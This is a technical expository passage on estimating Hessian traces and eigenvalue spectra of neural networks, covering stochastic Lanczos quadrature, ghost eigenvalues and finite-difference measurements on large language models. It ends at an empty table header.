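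In this experiment, they kept the statistics of the normalisation layers fixed during the measurement and included a penalty on large weights in the loss. Both choices affect any comparison of traces between papers. They report that the penalty adds $2\lambda$ to every diagonal entry of the Hessian, where $\lambda=0.0005$ is the penalty's strength. For a layer with a million weights, this adds 1,000 to the trace, whatever the network has learned.

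### When a trace near zero is not flat

*A Basin-Selection Perspective on Grokking via Singular Learning Theory* (2026) studies networks that begin to generalise long after fitting their training data. It treats the Hessian trace as a measure of average curvature, not of flatness in general, because positive and negative eigenvalues cancel in the sum.

The products already computed for the trace can tell a saddle point from a flat surface. Since $\mathbb{E}[vv^{\top}]=I$,

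$$\mathbb{E}\,\lVert Hv\rVert^2=\mathrm{tr}(H^2)=\sum_i\lambda_i^2 ,$$

and squares cannot cancel. At the saddle point $(0,0)$ of the two-weight network, the vectors $(1,1)$ and $(1,-1)$ give $v^{\top}Hv=-2$ and $2$, which average to zero, but $\lVert Hv\rVert^2$ is 2 both times. A surface that is flat to second order would give zero for both quantities. Bolshim and Kugaevskikh recommend this second average, or an estimate of the spectrum, for layers whose trace is close to zero.

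Cancellation between positive and negative eigenvalues also makes the trace harder to estimate. Suppose a Hessian has 1,000 eigenvalues of $+1$, 990 of $-1$ and the rest zero. The trace is 10, but the squared eigenvalues sum to 1,990, and a 10% error requires nearly 4,000 Gaussian vectors. Hutch++ does not solve this problem. For matrices with negative eigenvalues, Meyer and colleagues guarantee an error that is small relative to the sum of the absolute eigenvalues, here 1,990, rather than relative to the trace.

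### Software

PyHessian, a package by Yao and colleagues, computes the top eigenvalues by power iteration with deflation and estimates the trace with the Hutchinson estimator. It also estimates the spectral density and can spread the work over several machines.

The 2026 rewrite of pytorch-hessian-eigenthings offers Lanczos and power iteration for eigenvalues, and Hutch++ for the trace. According to the hessian-eigenthings overview page, it handles the Gauss-Newton matrix and the empirical Fisher as well as the Hessian, and works with transformer models from the Hugging Face and TransformerLens libraries. The new version is an alpha release that removes the old interface, according to PyPI's *pytorch-hessian-eigenthings* page, so code written for the earlier package needs version 0.0.2.

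Curvlinops, another PyTorch package, offers three trace estimators (Hutchinson, Hutch++ and XTrace), more than either of the other two packages. It also estimates $\lVert H\rVert_F^2$, which helps show when positive and negative eigenvalues cancel in the trace.

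## How is the whole distribution of eigenvalues estimated?

Power iteration and the Hutchinson estimator each return a single number. Stochastic Lanczos quadrature uses the same Hessian-vector products to approximate the whole spectral density. It computes a few dozen products for each of several random vectors and returns a short list of weighted points that represents the $n$ eigenvalues. Epperly and colleagues trace the algorithm to a 1996 paper by Bai, Fahey and Golub. Papyan (2018), in *The Full Spectrum of Deepnet Hessians at Scale*, and Ghorbani, Krishnan and Xiao (2019), in *An Investigation into Neural Net Optimization via Hessian Eigenvalue Density*, applied it to image classifiers with more than ten million weights.

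### The spectrum as one vector weights it

Let $v$ be a random vector of length 1, and let $c_i=u_i^{\top}v$ be its component along the eigenvector $u_i$. The squares $c_i^2$ add up to 1, and for every power $p$

$$v^{\top}H^pv=\sum_{i=1}^n c_i^2\lambda_i^p .$$

The right-hand side is the $p$-th moment (the average of $\lambda^p$) of a reweighted spectrum, in which $\lambda_i$ has weight $c_i^2$ instead of $1/n$. A random direction is equally likely to align with any eigenvector, so each $c_i^2$ equals $1/n$ on average, and averaging over many start vectors recovers the true density. The remaining task is to approximate the reweighted spectrum for a single $v$.

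### The Lanczos recurrence

The Lanczos method builds perpendicular unit vectors $q_1,q_2,\dots$ one at a time, starting from $q_1=v$ with $\beta_0=0$. Step $j$ has three parts:

1. Compute $Hq_j$ and record $\alpha_j=q_j^{\top}Hq_j$.
2. Subtract the parts of $Hq_j$ that lie along the last two vectors: $r=Hq_j-\alpha_jq_j-\beta_{j-1}q_{j-1}$.
3. Record $\beta_j=\lVert r\rVert$ and set $q_{j+1}=r/\beta_j$, stopping if $\beta_j=0$.

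Subtracting two vectors is enough because $H$ is symmetric. For an earlier vector $q_i$, with $i<j-1$, the overlap $q_i^{\top}Hq_j$ equals $(Hq_i)^{\top}q_j$. By the recurrence, $Hq_i$ is a linear combination of $q_{i-1}$, $q_i$ and $q_{i+1}$, which are all perpendicular to $q_j$, so the overlap is zero.

After $m$ steps ($m$ now counts steps, not training examples), the recorded numbers form a small matrix that is zero except on its diagonal and the two neighbouring lines:

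$$T=\begin{pmatrix}\alpha_1&\beta_1&&\\ \beta_1&\alpha_2&\ddots&\\ &\ddots&\ddots&\beta_{m-1}\\ &&\beta_{m-1}&\alpha_m\end{pmatrix}.$$

The matrix $T=Q^{\top}HQ$, where $Q$ has columns $q_1,\dots,q_m$, is the Hessian restricted to the directions explored so far. After 90 steps, $T$ is a 90 × 90 matrix, and a computer can find all its eigenvalues almost instantly.

The eigenvalues $\theta_1,\dots,\theta_m$ of $T$ are the nodes, the positions of the weighted points. The weight $w_k$ of node $\theta_k$ is the square of the first component of the corresponding unit eigenvector of $T$. The first coordinate of $T$ represents the start vector $v$, so $w_k$ is the analogue for $T$ of $c_i^2$ for $H$. The weights add up to 1.

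### Three eigenvalues and two steps

Take $H=\mathrm{diag}(3,1,0)$ and $v=(1,1,1)/\sqrt3$. The first step gives

$$\alpha_1=\tfrac{3+1+0}{3}=\tfrac43,\qquad \beta_1=\tfrac{\sqrt{14}}{3}\approx1.247,\qquad q_2=\tfrac{1}{\sqrt{42}}(5,-1,-4).$$

The second step gives $\alpha_2=\tfrac{3\cdot25+1}{42}=\tfrac{38}{21}\approx1.810$, so

$$T\approx\begin{pmatrix}1.333&1.247\\1.247&1.810\end{pmatrix}.$$

Its eigenvalues are about 2.84 and 0.30, with weights of about 0.41 and 0.59. The table compares the moments of these two points, calculated before rounding, with those of the three true eigenvalues.

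| Average of | True spectrum | Two weighted points |
|---|---|---|
| $\lambda$ | 4/3 ≈ 1.333 | 1.333 |
| $\lambda^2$ | 10/3 ≈ 3.333 | 3.333 |
| $\lambda^3$ | 28/3 ≈ 9.333 | 9.333 |
| $\lambda^4$ | 82/3 ≈ 27.333 | 26.476 |

Two steps match the first three moments exactly but not the fourth. A third step would return the eigenvalues 3, 1 and 0, each with weight one third.

The start vector in this example has equal components along all three eigenvectors, so its reweighted spectrum matches the true one. Starting from $(2,1,1)/\sqrt6$ would give the eigenvalue 3 a weight of two thirds and raise the first moment from 4/3 to 13/6. Averaging over random start vectors would correct this error, but taking more steps would not.

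### Why $m$ steps match $2m-1$ moments

Chen (2024), in *The Lanczos algorithm for matrix functions*, proves the result with orthogonal polynomials. A shorter argument uses only the shape of $T$. Collecting the recurrence for all $m$ steps gives

$$HQ=QT+\beta_m\,q_{m+1}e_m^{\top},$$

where $e_m$ is the last coordinate vector. The final term is the part of the last product that leaves the explored directions. Each multiplication by $T$ spreads the first coordinate vector $e_1$ by only one position, so $T^{j}e_1$ has a zero in its last entry until $j=m-1$. The final term therefore has no effect up to that power, and

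$$H^{j}v=QT^{j}e_1\qquad\text{for } j\le m-1.$$

A moment of order $2m-1$ splits into two vectors of this kind with one $H$ between them:

$$v^{\top}H^{2m-1}v=(H^{m-1}v)^{\top}H\,(H^{m-1}v)=e_1^{\top}T^{m-1}(Q^{\top}HQ)T^{m-1}e_1=e_1^{\top}T^{2m-1}e_1 .$$

The last expression equals $\sum_kw_k\theta_k^{2m-1}$, and lower moments split the same way. Each Hessian-vector product therefore gives about two moments, because the resulting vector appears on both sides. A list of $m$ points that matches moments in this way is a Gaussian quadrature rule, which gives the method its name.

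### From weighted points to a curve

To draw a density, researchers replace each point with a narrow bell curve $g_\sigma$ of standard deviation $\sigma$ and average over $K$ start vectors:

$$\hat\phi(t)=\frac1K\sum_{l=1}^{K}\sum_{k=1}^{m}w_k^{(l)}\,g_\sigma\big(t-\theta_k^{(l)}\big).$$

The unsmoothed list can also be used to estimate the sum of any function $f$ over the eigenvalues, which is approximately $n$ times the weighted average of $f(\theta_k)$. *Make the most of what you have* (2025) points out that the same set of runs can be reused for any number of functions. But the error from the random vectors falls only as $1/\sqrt K$, as with the plain Hutchinson estimator, while the error of Hutch++ falls faster.

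The method therefore has two sources of error. More steps reduce the error in approximating each reweighted spectrum, and more vectors reduce the difference between the average reweighted spectrum and the true one.

### A check against exact eigenvalues

Ghorbani and colleagues tested the method on a network small enough to compute the exact spectrum. The network had one hidden layer of 20 units and 15,910 weights, and was trained on 1,000 handwritten digits from the MNIST dataset. With a smoothing variance of $\sigma^2=10^{-5}$, 80 steps reduced the quadrature error for a given start vector to about $10^{-14}$, the limit of double-precision arithmetic. With 90 steps and ten start vectors, the area between the estimated and exact smoothed curves (the $L_1$ distance) was about 0.0012, compared with 2 for curves that don't overlap.

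That small distance is weak evidence that the estimate captures the outliers. If the network had ten outliers, moving all of them into the bulk would change the curve by $2\times10/15{,}910\approx0.0013$, about as much as the reported error. A separate plot of the range from 0.4 to 10 is better evidence, because the estimate reproduces the outliers there.

The same test compared Lanczos with an older approach that replaces the bell curve with a fixed Chebyshev polynomial. At degree 90, the polynomial's artefacts hid almost all the detail, even with exact moments. A bell curve this narrow is hard to approximate with a polynomial over the whole range of eigenvalues, and degree 500 still left a visible difference. Lanczos instead adapts its nodes to the spectrum. Papyan also tried both approaches and found the polynomial one "temperamental and problematic". *Randomized matrix-free quadrature*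 (2022) recommends using Lanczos even to compute the polynomial method's coefficients.

#### The concentration bound

For the error due to the random vectors, Ghorbani and colleagues proved that at any fixed point $t$, and for any $x>0$,

$$P\left(|\phi_\sigma(t)-\hat\phi_\sigma(t)|>\sqrt{\tfrac{2}{\pi\sigma^2}}\Big(\sqrt{\tfrac{x}{nK}}+\tfrac{x}{nK}\Big)\right)\le2e^{-x}.$$

Here $\phi_\sigma$ is the exact smoothed density, and $\hat\phi_\sigma$ is the average over start vectors before any quadrature error. The number of weights $n$ appears in the denominator, so larger networks need fewer vectors. For $n=10^7$, $K=10$, $\sigma^2=10^{-5}$ and $x=5$, the error is below 0.056 with almost 99% probability. The curve can be as high as 126, so this is a tight guarantee for the bulk. But a single outlier raises the curve by only $126/n\approx0.00001$, thousands of times less than the 0.056 bound.

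#### Cost

Each Lanczos step needs one Hessian-vector product over the whole dataset. On ten Tesla P100 processors, 90 steps took about an hour for the CIFAR-10 image dataset. On the much larger ImageNet, 90 steps took about 20 hours for a ResNet-18, roughly half its training time, and about three days for Inception V3, a network with 27 million weights. These times are for a single start vector.

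The computation takes much less time on smaller datasets. In *Deep Curvature Suite*, which presents a software package for such measurements, Granziol, Wan and Garipov (2019) report 27.9 seconds per step for a VGG-16 network with 15.3 million weights on CIFAR-100, or about 47 minutes for a hundred steps on one consumer graphics card.

The recurrence must use the same matrix at every step, so Ghorbani and colleagues fixed every source of randomness, including dropout, data augmentation and the order of the examples. They also summed the products in double precision.

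### What the theory guarantees

The accuracy of $10^{-14}$ was found for one spectrum. Ghorbani and colleagues quote a standard bound on the quadrature error, which shrinks exponentially with the number of steps. Chen, Trogdon and Ubaru (2021) worked out the constants in *Analysis of stochastic Lanczos quadrature for spectrum approximation*. With $\sigma^2=10^{-5}$ and the eigenvalues scaled to lie between −1 and 1, the bound guarantees an error as small as half the curve's maximum height only after more than 33,900 steps.

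Their own analysis drops the smoothing and compares cumulative distributions, which give the share of eigenvalues below each value. The Wasserstein distance is the area between two such curves, and it measures how far one distribution's mass must move to produce the other. To keep it below a fraction $\tau$ of the full range of eigenvalues, with probability at least $1-\eta$, it is enough to use

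$$m>\frac{12}{\tau}+\frac12\ \text{ steps and }\ K>\frac{4\ln(2n/\eta)}{(n+2)\,\tau^2}\ \text{ vectors.}$$

For $n=10^7$, $\tau=0.01$ and $\eta=0.01$, this means 1,201 steps but only one vector. The dependence on $1/\tau$ is unavoidable in the worst case, because for every $\tau$ the algorithm fails on some matrix if it uses fewer than $1/(8\tau)$ matrix-vector products in total.

The Wasserstein distance is as insensitive to outliers as the $L_1$ distance. Moving one eigenvalue across the whole range changes the distance by $1/n$ of that range, so an estimate could satisfy the bound and still miss every outlier.

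Chen and colleagues also give error limits that researchers can compute after a run. The cumulative curve of the weighted points jumps at each node, where the cumulative curve of the reweighted spectrum must lie between the values before and after the jump. In the example with three eigenvalues, the estimated curve jumps from 0 to 0.59 at the node 0.30, where the true share is one third, and from 0.59 to 1 at 2.84, where the true share is two thirds. For a ResNet-20 trained on CIFAR-10, there is a 99% probability that roughly 94 to 99% of the eigenvalues lie between −0.1 and 0.1, based on limits of this kind with an allowance for the random vectors. The limits are loose where one node represents a tight cluster, because the jump there is large.

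### Can one random vector be enough?

Granziol and colleagues argue that it can, and that averaging over more vectors wastes computation. They consider the relative error of $v^{\top}Hv$ as an estimate of the trace. For a matrix with only positive eigenvalues, they bound its square, up to a constant factor, by

$$\frac{1}{1+(n-1)/\kappa^2},$$

where $\kappa$ is the condition number, the ratio of the largest eigenvalue to the smallest. If $\kappa$ stays fixed as the network grows, the error vanishes. If the matrix has only one nonzero eigenvalue, the error doesn't shrink at all.

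Trained networks do not clearly meet the condition. Their Hessians have some negative eigenvalues and many close to zero, so $\kappa$ is enormous or undefined. Even $\kappa=10^4$ with $n=10^7$ gives a bound of 0.91, which guarantees almost nothing. Granziol and colleagues defend the assumption by arguing that the Marchenko–Pastur distribution, a standard result for random matrices, describes neural network spectra well. But Papyan found that the residual term of a VGG-11's Hessian had a power-law tail, which no classical random-matrix distribution explains.

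Their experiment is more persuasive than their argument. Two start vectors on the VGG-16 gave largest eigenvalues of 6.8885 and 6.8891, smallest eigenvalues of −0.0455 and −0.0456, and plots that looked nearly identical.

The analysis by Chen and colleagues supports a narrower version of the claim that holds for any set of eigenvalues. For any fixed value, the reweighted share of eigenvalues below it differs from the true share by more than $\tau$ with probability at most $2e^{-K(n+2)\tau^2}$, where $K$ is the number of vectors and $n$ is the number of weights. With one vector and 15.3 million weights, the chance of an error above 0.1 percentage points is less than one in a million.

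In a large network, one vector is enough to estimate what share of directions is flat or steep, provided the run has enough steps. It may not be enough for sums such as the trace, which a few large eigenvalues can dominate.

### Ghost eigenvalues

In exact arithmetic, the recurrence keeps all its vectors perpendicular. On a computer, rounding errors build up and later vectors drift back towards directions the method has already found. According to Chris Paige's classical analysis, this happens when a node converges to an eigenvalue. The method then finds the same eigenvalue again, and $T$ acquires duplicate nodes, known as ghosts.

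In Chen's example, the largest eigenvalues are 1000, 588.17 and 345.97. The computed $T$ had three nodes at 1000 and at least two at 588.17, so counting nodes would give the wrong number of outliers.

The usual remedy, reorthogonalisation, subtracts from each new vector its components along all the earlier ones. Storing those vectors takes 3.6 gigabytes for $10^7$ weights and 90 steps, whereas the plain recurrence keeps only three vectors, or 120 megabytes. Papyan ran the plain recurrence on one graphics processor and estimated that reorthogonalisation multiplies the running time by the number of steps. That estimate seems too high, because the extra work doesn't grow with the size of the dataset, and Ghorbani and colleagues found it negligible next to the Hessian-vector products.

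Researchers disagree about whether the remedy is necessary. Granziol and colleagues call it essential for accurate weights. Chen argues that the widespread reluctance to go without it is often unfounded, and cites a theorem by Anne Greenbaum. The theorem shows that the computed $T$ is what exact arithmetic would produce for a slightly different problem, in which a tight cluster of eigenvalues with nearly the same total weight replaces each original eigenvalue. The ghosts therefore share the weight of one eigenvalue, and smoothing merges them into a single peak of about the right height.

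Ghost eigenvalues still waste steps, and Chen and colleagues found the delay worst for spectra with isolated large eigenvalues, which are usual in trained classifiers. Skipping reorthogonalisation is reasonable when estimating a smoothed density with limited memory, but not when counting outliers. *Hessian Spectral Analysis at Foundation Model Scale* (2026) analyses how ghosts arise when finite differences replace exact products, as they do in its measurements of very large models.

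### How to read a density plot

#### Smoothing width

If the width $\sigma$ is too large, separate features of the spectrum merge, and if it is too small for the number of nodes, the curve shows peaks produced by the nodes rather than the spectrum. Roh and Yang (2026), in *Accurate Density of States Estimation*, illustrate this with a matrix of 48 rows, using five runs of ten steps. At $\sigma=0.5$ the estimate roughly followed the exact smoothed curve, but at $\sigma=0.1$ it had sharp peaks and valleys that were weak or absent in the exact curve.

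Default widths in software can be much larger than published ones. The *Spectral density* page of the hessian-eigenthings documentation gives a default width equal to the range of eigenvalues divided by the number of steps. For the small MNIST network, whose eigenvalues run from about −0.2 to 10, 80 steps would give $\sigma\approx0.13$. That is 40 times the width Ghorbani and colleagues used, and it would blur most of the detail in the bulk, which spans only −0.2 to 0.4.

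Smoothing can also suggest negative curvature where there is none. A Gauss-Newton matrix has no negative eigenvalues, but if many of its eigenvalues are zero, half of the smoothed peak at zero lies below zero. Granziol and colleagues plot the weighted points as vertical lines instead of smoothing them, because smoothing changes the moments that Lanczos matched. For example, it adds $\sigma^2$ to the second moment. Roh and Yang fit a smooth rising curve to the cumulative distribution and differentiate it, so they don't have to choose a smoothing width. They tested this on matrices from scientific applications.

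#### The height of an outlier

One eigenvalue among ten million has $10^{-7}$ of the total mass. Its peak is invisible next to the bulk on a linear vertical axis, so plots meant to show outliers need a logarithmic axis.

Even then, the position of a peak is more reliable than its height. For a Gaussian start vector, the weight of a single eigenvalue averages $1/n$ but has a standard deviation of about $\sqrt2/n$. Averaging ten vectors still leaves an error of about 45%, which is too large to tell from the height whether a peak contains one eigenvalue or two. Papyan dealt with the outliers separately by first computing the top eigenvectors, one for each class in the data, and then applying Lanczos to what remained.

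#### Nodes are not eigenvalues

Neither node in the worked example is an eigenvalue of $H$. The node at 2.84 is close to 3, but the one at 0.30 represents both 1 and 0. Granziol and colleagues warn that $m$ steps do not generally return the $m$ largest eigenvalues, contrary to a common belief. The weighted average of the nodes (the first moment) must equal $v^{\top}Hv$, which is typically close to the average eigenvalue. If all the nodes were at the top of the spectrum, their average would be far higher.

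A test of the method used an artificial matrix with 1,000 rows, whose eigenvalues included a large group of zeros, a bulk and some outliers. After five steps, the method had found the zeros and the two extreme eigenvalues but missed outliers near 20 and 30. After thirty steps, it had also captured the shape of the bulk.

A node can be checked at no extra cost. If $s$ is the unit eigenvector of $T$ for the node $\theta$, the equation for $HQ$ gives

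$$\lVert H(Qs)-\theta\,(Qs)\rVert=\beta_m\,|s_m| ,$$

where $s_m$ is the last component of $s$. Some eigenvalue of $H$ must lie within this distance of $\theta$. In the example $\beta_2\approx0.74$, and the distances are 0.57 for the node at 2.84 and 0.47 for the node at 0.30, too large to treat either as an eigenvalue. For a converged outlier the distance is close to zero.

A node very close to zero can represent a mixture of slightly negative, zero and slightly positive eigenvalues, so its sign does not show how many of them are negative. In the VGG-16 that Granziol and colleagues measured, about 37% of the Hessian's spectral mass lay on negative nodes, but without a single node at −0.0003 the figure was 0.05%. The 37% is therefore not reliable evidence that more than a third of the directions curve downwards.

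## Can the Hessian of a large language model be measured?

The Hessian of a large language model can be measured, but the measurements become less detailed as models grow. The most detailed spectrum of a language model was computed with 1,200 Hessian-vector products on a network with 168 million weights. The only published spectrum for a model with 120 billion weights used ten products. Large models run on software built to compute first derivatives quickly, and much of it computes second derivatives slowly or not at all.

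### What gets in the way

A model with tens of billions of weights is usually sharded, or split across many processors. PyTorch's standard tool for this is Fully Sharded Data Parallel (FSDP). Computing an exact Hessian-vector product involves differentiating the gradient, which requires a record of every operation that produced it. Granziol (2025) explains in *HessFormer* that FSDP combines the processors' gradients outside that record and then clears them, so there is nothing left to differentiate a second time.

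Attention layers cause a separate problem. Attention compares every token in a text with every other, so a sequence of $N$ tokens produces a table with $N^2$ entries. FlashAttention, the usual fast implementation, computes the table in small tiles and never stores it whole, but it does not support second derivatives. Researchers who need them often switch to slower code, as in *Momentum Streams for Optimizer-Inspired Transformers* (2026). With 8,192 tokens, 12 attention heads and a batch of four texts, one set of tables has 3.2 billion entries and takes up 6.4 gigabytes at two bytes per entry. Ordinary automatic differentiation keeps several sets, and at that length it runs out of memory on an 80-gigabyte processor, even for a single layer.

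This obstacle is shrinking. *FlashBoB* (Givans, Crawshaw and Liu, 2026) extended the tiling method to exact second derivatives and reached 262,144 tokens on the same processor. Across ten complete models, its code was 1.6 to 3.8 times as fast as the fastest exact alternative that fitted in memory.

Large models often use bfloat16, a 16-bit format that adds rounding error because it keeps only two or three significant digits. Lanczos is sensitive to such errors, and correcting for them by reorthogonalisation requires storing every vector. For 70 billion weights, ten vectors at four bytes per number take 2.8 terabytes. The eight processors in Granziol's server had 1.12 terabytes of memory in total.

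In *A Defense of the Quadratic Model*, Meterez, Nair and colleagues (2026) ran 1,200 reorthogonalised Lanczos steps on the 168-million-weight model, and the stored vectors filled about 750 gigabytes across 16 H100 processors. Without reorthogonalisation, the recurrence lost accuracy after about 100 steps. Their rule of thumb is that $m$ steps resolve eigenvalues down to about $\lambda_{\max}/m^2$, which is 1.4 million times smaller than the largest eigenvalue for 1,200 steps but only 100 times smaller for ten. The resolution is worse for a Hessian with large eigenvalues of both signs, because Lanczos has to find both ends of the spectrum first. A ten-step run therefore cannot test claims about the small eigenvalues, such as the power law reported in *Investigating the Overlooked Hessian Structure*.

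Because of these costs, most studies use models with no more than about ten million weights, according to *A Scalable Measure of Loss Landscape Curvature for Analyzing the Training Dynamics* (Kalra, Gagnon-Audet and colleagues, 2026). The paper measures how far a training step can go before the loss rises. This method needs no Hessian-vector products and works for models with up to seven billion weights.

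### HessFormer: exact products for 70 billion weights

HessFormer computes the exact Hessian-vector product without FSDP. It uses a Hugging Face Transformers feature that places whole layers on different processors and keeps the record of the gradient's computation intact. It then differentiates twice, with FlashAttention switched off. Because the layers run one after another, only one processor works at a time. Granziol reports that each product takes three hours on eight H200 processors.

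Granziol computed spectra for a model with 1.5 billion weights on one processor and on several, and the results were nearly identical. Granziol also ran Lanczos on this model with and without reorthogonalisation. Without it, several ghost eigenvalues had appeared by step 25, so Granziol recommends fewer than 20 steps and often uses ten.

The main measurement used DeepSeek's distilled 70-billion-parameter Llama model. On a quarter of the Wikitext dataset, the nodes ranged from −82,222 to 21,408, with almost all the weight on a single node near zero. On 1% of a news dataset, they ranged from −72,160 to 23,686. Granziol calls such large negative values strange for a trained model, since they indicate directions in which the loss would fall steeply.

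Some of these nodes may be artefacts. One eigenvalue among 70 billion should have a weight of about $1.4\times10^{-11}$. The most negative Wikitext node has a weight of $2.3\times10^{-11}$, which is close to that value, but one negative node in the news measurement has a weight of $2.7\times10^{-18}$, which is millions of times too small. Granziol dismissed an outlier with a tiny weight in the 1.5-billion-parameter model as a probable ghost, and the same reasoning applies here.

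### Products from two gradients

Granziol and Khurshid Juarev took the other route in *Hessian Spectral Analysis at Foundation Model Scale*, keeping FSDP and giving up the exact product. They compute the gradient at two nearby points and subtract:

$$Hv\approx\frac{\nabla L(w+\varepsilon v)-\nabla L(w-\varepsilon v)}{2\varepsilon},$$

where $v$ has length 1. Each processor shifts its own share of the weights by $\varepsilon v$, runs an ordinary gradient pass, shifts them the other way and runs another. No step needs a second derivative, so FlashAttention and FSDP both work as usual.

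Stepping in both directions makes the estimate much more accurate. In the two-weight network at $(1,1)$, with $v=(1,1)/\sqrt2$, both entries of $Hv$ equal 1.414. With $\varepsilon=0.1$, the two-sided formula gives 1.418, while a one-sided difference, $(\nabla L(w+\varepsilon v)-\nabla L(w))/\varepsilon$, gives 1.568.

#### The best step size

A large step makes the formula inaccurate because the curvature changes along the way, and a small step amplifies rounding errors. To find the best compromise, expand the gradient along $v$:

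$$\nabla L(w\pm\varepsilon v)=g\pm\varepsilon Hv+\tfrac{\varepsilon^2}{2}a\pm\tfrac{\varepsilon^3}{6}b+\dots$$

Here $a$ and $b$ are the second and third derivatives of the gradient in the direction $v$. Subtraction removes $g$ and $a$, and dividing by $2\varepsilon$ leaves $Hv$ plus a truncation error of size $\varepsilon^2\lVert b\rVert/6$. If the arithmetic has relative precision $u$, each gradient carries a rounding error of about $u\lVert g\rVert$, which the division turns into about $u\lVert g\rVert/\varepsilon$. The total is

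$$E(\varepsilon)=\frac{\varepsilon^2}{6}\lVert b\rVert+\frac{u}{\varepsilon}\lVert g\rVert .$$

Setting its derivative to zero gives

$$\varepsilon^*=\left(\frac{3u\lVert g\rVert}{\lVert b\rVert}\right)^{1/3},\qquad E(\varepsilon^*)=\tfrac12\lVert b\rVert\,(\varepsilon^*)^2 .$$

The smallest achievable error therefore grows as $u^{2/3}$. With $\lVert g\rVert=\lVert b\rVert=1$, the best step in single precision ($u\approx1.2\times10^{-7}$) is 0.007, and the error is 0.000025. In bfloat16 ($u\approx0.0039$), the best step is 0.23, and the error is 0.026, about a thousand times larger.

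For any step size $\varepsilon$, the formula exactly equals the average of $H(w+tv)\,v$ for $t$ between $-\varepsilon$ and $\varepsilon$. Granziol and Juarev present this averaging as a possible advantage because it smooths out small ripples in the loss. But Lanczos requires all the products to come from a single matrix, and with a large step they don't, because the averaged Hessian depends on $v$.

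#### Speed

Each Hessian-vector product takes two gradient passes and some quick vector arithmetic. Granziol and Juarev report 22 seconds per product for a 32-billion-weight Qwen model on eight processors, compared with 90 seconds for HessFormer. On a 0.6-billion-weight model, going from one processor to eight cut the time from 12.4 to 2.2 seconds. The rest of the Lanczos step added less than 2% to the time.

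#### Which steps work in practice

Granziol and Juarev tested step sizes on Pythia-160M, a small language model, using full reorthogonalisation and 1,000 examples from its public training data, the Pile. Steps between $10^{-4}$ and $10^{-3}$ produced clear outliers in the spectrum. At $10^{-5}$ and $10^{-2}$, the spectrum looked like that of a random matrix. Using 30 times as much data barely changed the result, and Pythia-1.4B gave similar spectra throughout the working range.

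This range is lower than the $10^{-3}$ to $10^{-2}$ that the same paper suggests for single precision. The difference is consistent with the theory if $\lVert b\rVert$ is much larger than $\lVert g\rVert$. A best step of $3\times10^{-4}$ implies that it is about 13,000 times larger. Nobody knows this ratio in advance, so a new model needs its own sweep of step sizes.

The Pythia spectra also changed little when the Lanczos vectors were stored in bfloat16. Meterez and colleagues lost accuracy with a more precise 16-bit format, but they were resolving much smaller eigenvalues over 1,200 steps. Storage in bfloat16 may therefore be adequate for outliers but not for the tail.

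### The spectrum of a 120-billion-parameter model

The largest model that Granziol and Juarev measured was OpenAI's open-weight model with 120 billion parameters. They used Wikitext in sequences of 64 tokens, a step of $10^{-4}$ and ten Lanczos steps without reorthogonalisation. The spectrum had very large negative eigenvalues. They interpret these as a sign that the model had clearly not memorised the text, and suggest that this may bear on hallucination. They call their plot of the spectrum "only indicative", because they do not know the model's training data and lacked the resources to vary the sample size.

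Ten Lanczos steps would be enough to show that a large negative eigenvalue exists, provided the Hessian-vector products are accurate. Lanczos nodes always lie between the smallest and largest eigenvalues, so a node far below zero implies an eigenvalue at least as low. Ghost eigenvalues would mainly affect the apparent number of outliers.

The accuracy of the Hessian-vector products is a bigger concern. A random vector of length 1 spreads over all $n$ weights, so a step of length $\varepsilon$ along it moves each weight by only about $\varepsilon/\sqrt n$.

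| Model | Step $\varepsilon$ | Typical shift per weight | Spectrum |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia-160M | $10^{-5}$ | $8\times10^{-10}$ | no clear outliers |
| Pythia-160M | $10^{-4}$ | $8\times10^{-9}$ | clear outliers |
| Pythia-1.4B | $10^{-4}$ | $3\times10^{-9}$ | similar up to $\varepsilon=10^{-3}$ |
| OpenAI 120B | $10^{-4}$ | $3\times10^{-10}$ | large negative nodes |

The shift in the 120-billion-parameter model is smaller than the one that failed in Pythia-160M. Near 0.02, neighbouring single-precision numbers are $1.9\times10^{-9}$ apart, so adding $3\times10^{-10}$ to a weight of that size usually leaves it unchanged. Matching the shift that worked for Pythia-160M would take a step of about 0.003. Later Lanczos vectors may be concentrated on fewer weights, which would reduce the problem. Still, Granziol and Juarev's error analysis assumes unbiased, independent errors, and the errors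 from shifts that round to zero are neither unbiased nor independent.

HessFormer reports large negative eigenvalues in the 70-billion-parameter model even with exact Hessian-vector products, so finite differences probably don't fully explain such values. A small sample of text could also be a cause, since the negative eigenvalues in HessFormer's measurements of Pythia-12B on the Pile disappeared with more of the data.

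#### Do negative eigenvalues show that text was not memorised?

Negative curvature can only come from the residual term $R$, which is weighted by the model's prediction errors. If the model predicted every token correctly with complete confidence, $R$ would vanish and so would the negative eigenvalues. Large negative eigenvalues therefore rule out perfect memorisation of the whole sample, but a loss above zero also rules it out and takes only one forward pass to measure.

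They rule out little else. The Hessian is an average over the sample, so a few badly predicted passages could account for all the negative curvature even if the model has memorised the rest. Small prediction errors can also produce large negative eigenvalues if the network's outputs curve sharply with respect to its parameters. And 64-token sequences provide little context for identifying a passage from the training data.

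The best evidence for the memorisation interpretation comes from the same Pythia-12B measurements. On Wikipedia, which Granziol treats as text the model was not trained on, the large negative eigenvalues persisted even with more data. However, the Pile includes English Wikipedia, so the comparison may not be between seen and unseen text.

Negative eigenvalues also appear on training data. In *WinQ*, Li, Liu and colleagues (2026) measured the Hessian of a one-billion-parameter Llama model during training with weights rounded to between one and four bits. On the training data, positive and negative eigenvalues had comparable total weight, which they interpret as a sign that the model was stuck near saddle points. Meterez and colleagues also found negative eigenvalues in their model. After rescaling the Hessian to account for the Adam optimiser, they traced the largest to a single type of layer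 and suspect that nearly inactive neurons cause them.

A large negative eigenvalue does not mean that a large improvement is available. For an eigenvalue of −82,222, the quadratic approximation predicts that a step of length 0.01 along the eigenvector lowers the loss by 4.1. The loss cannot fall below zero, so for a model with a loss of 2.5 the approximation must break down before the step reaches that length. A better test of the memorisation interpretation would use a model with public training data and compare seen and unseen passages with the same average loss.

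### Does curvature couple the layers?

Many methods treat the Hessian as block-diagonal, with one block per layer and zeros elsewhere. K-FAC, for example, approximates each layer's curvature separately. This approximation makes the matrix much easier to invert, but it assumes that changing one layer's weights does not affect the gradient of the loss with respect to another layer's weights.

Granziol and Juarev tested this with random vectors. For layer $b$, the full product is

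$$(Hv)_b=H_{bb}v_b+\sum_{k\neq b}H_{bk}v_k .$$

They computed it once with the whole vector and once with every entry outside layer $b$ set to zero, which leaves only the first term. If the Hessian were block-diagonal, the two results would be identical, with a relative error of 0 and a cosine of 1.

| Model | Layers | Relative error | Cosine |
|---|---|---|---|
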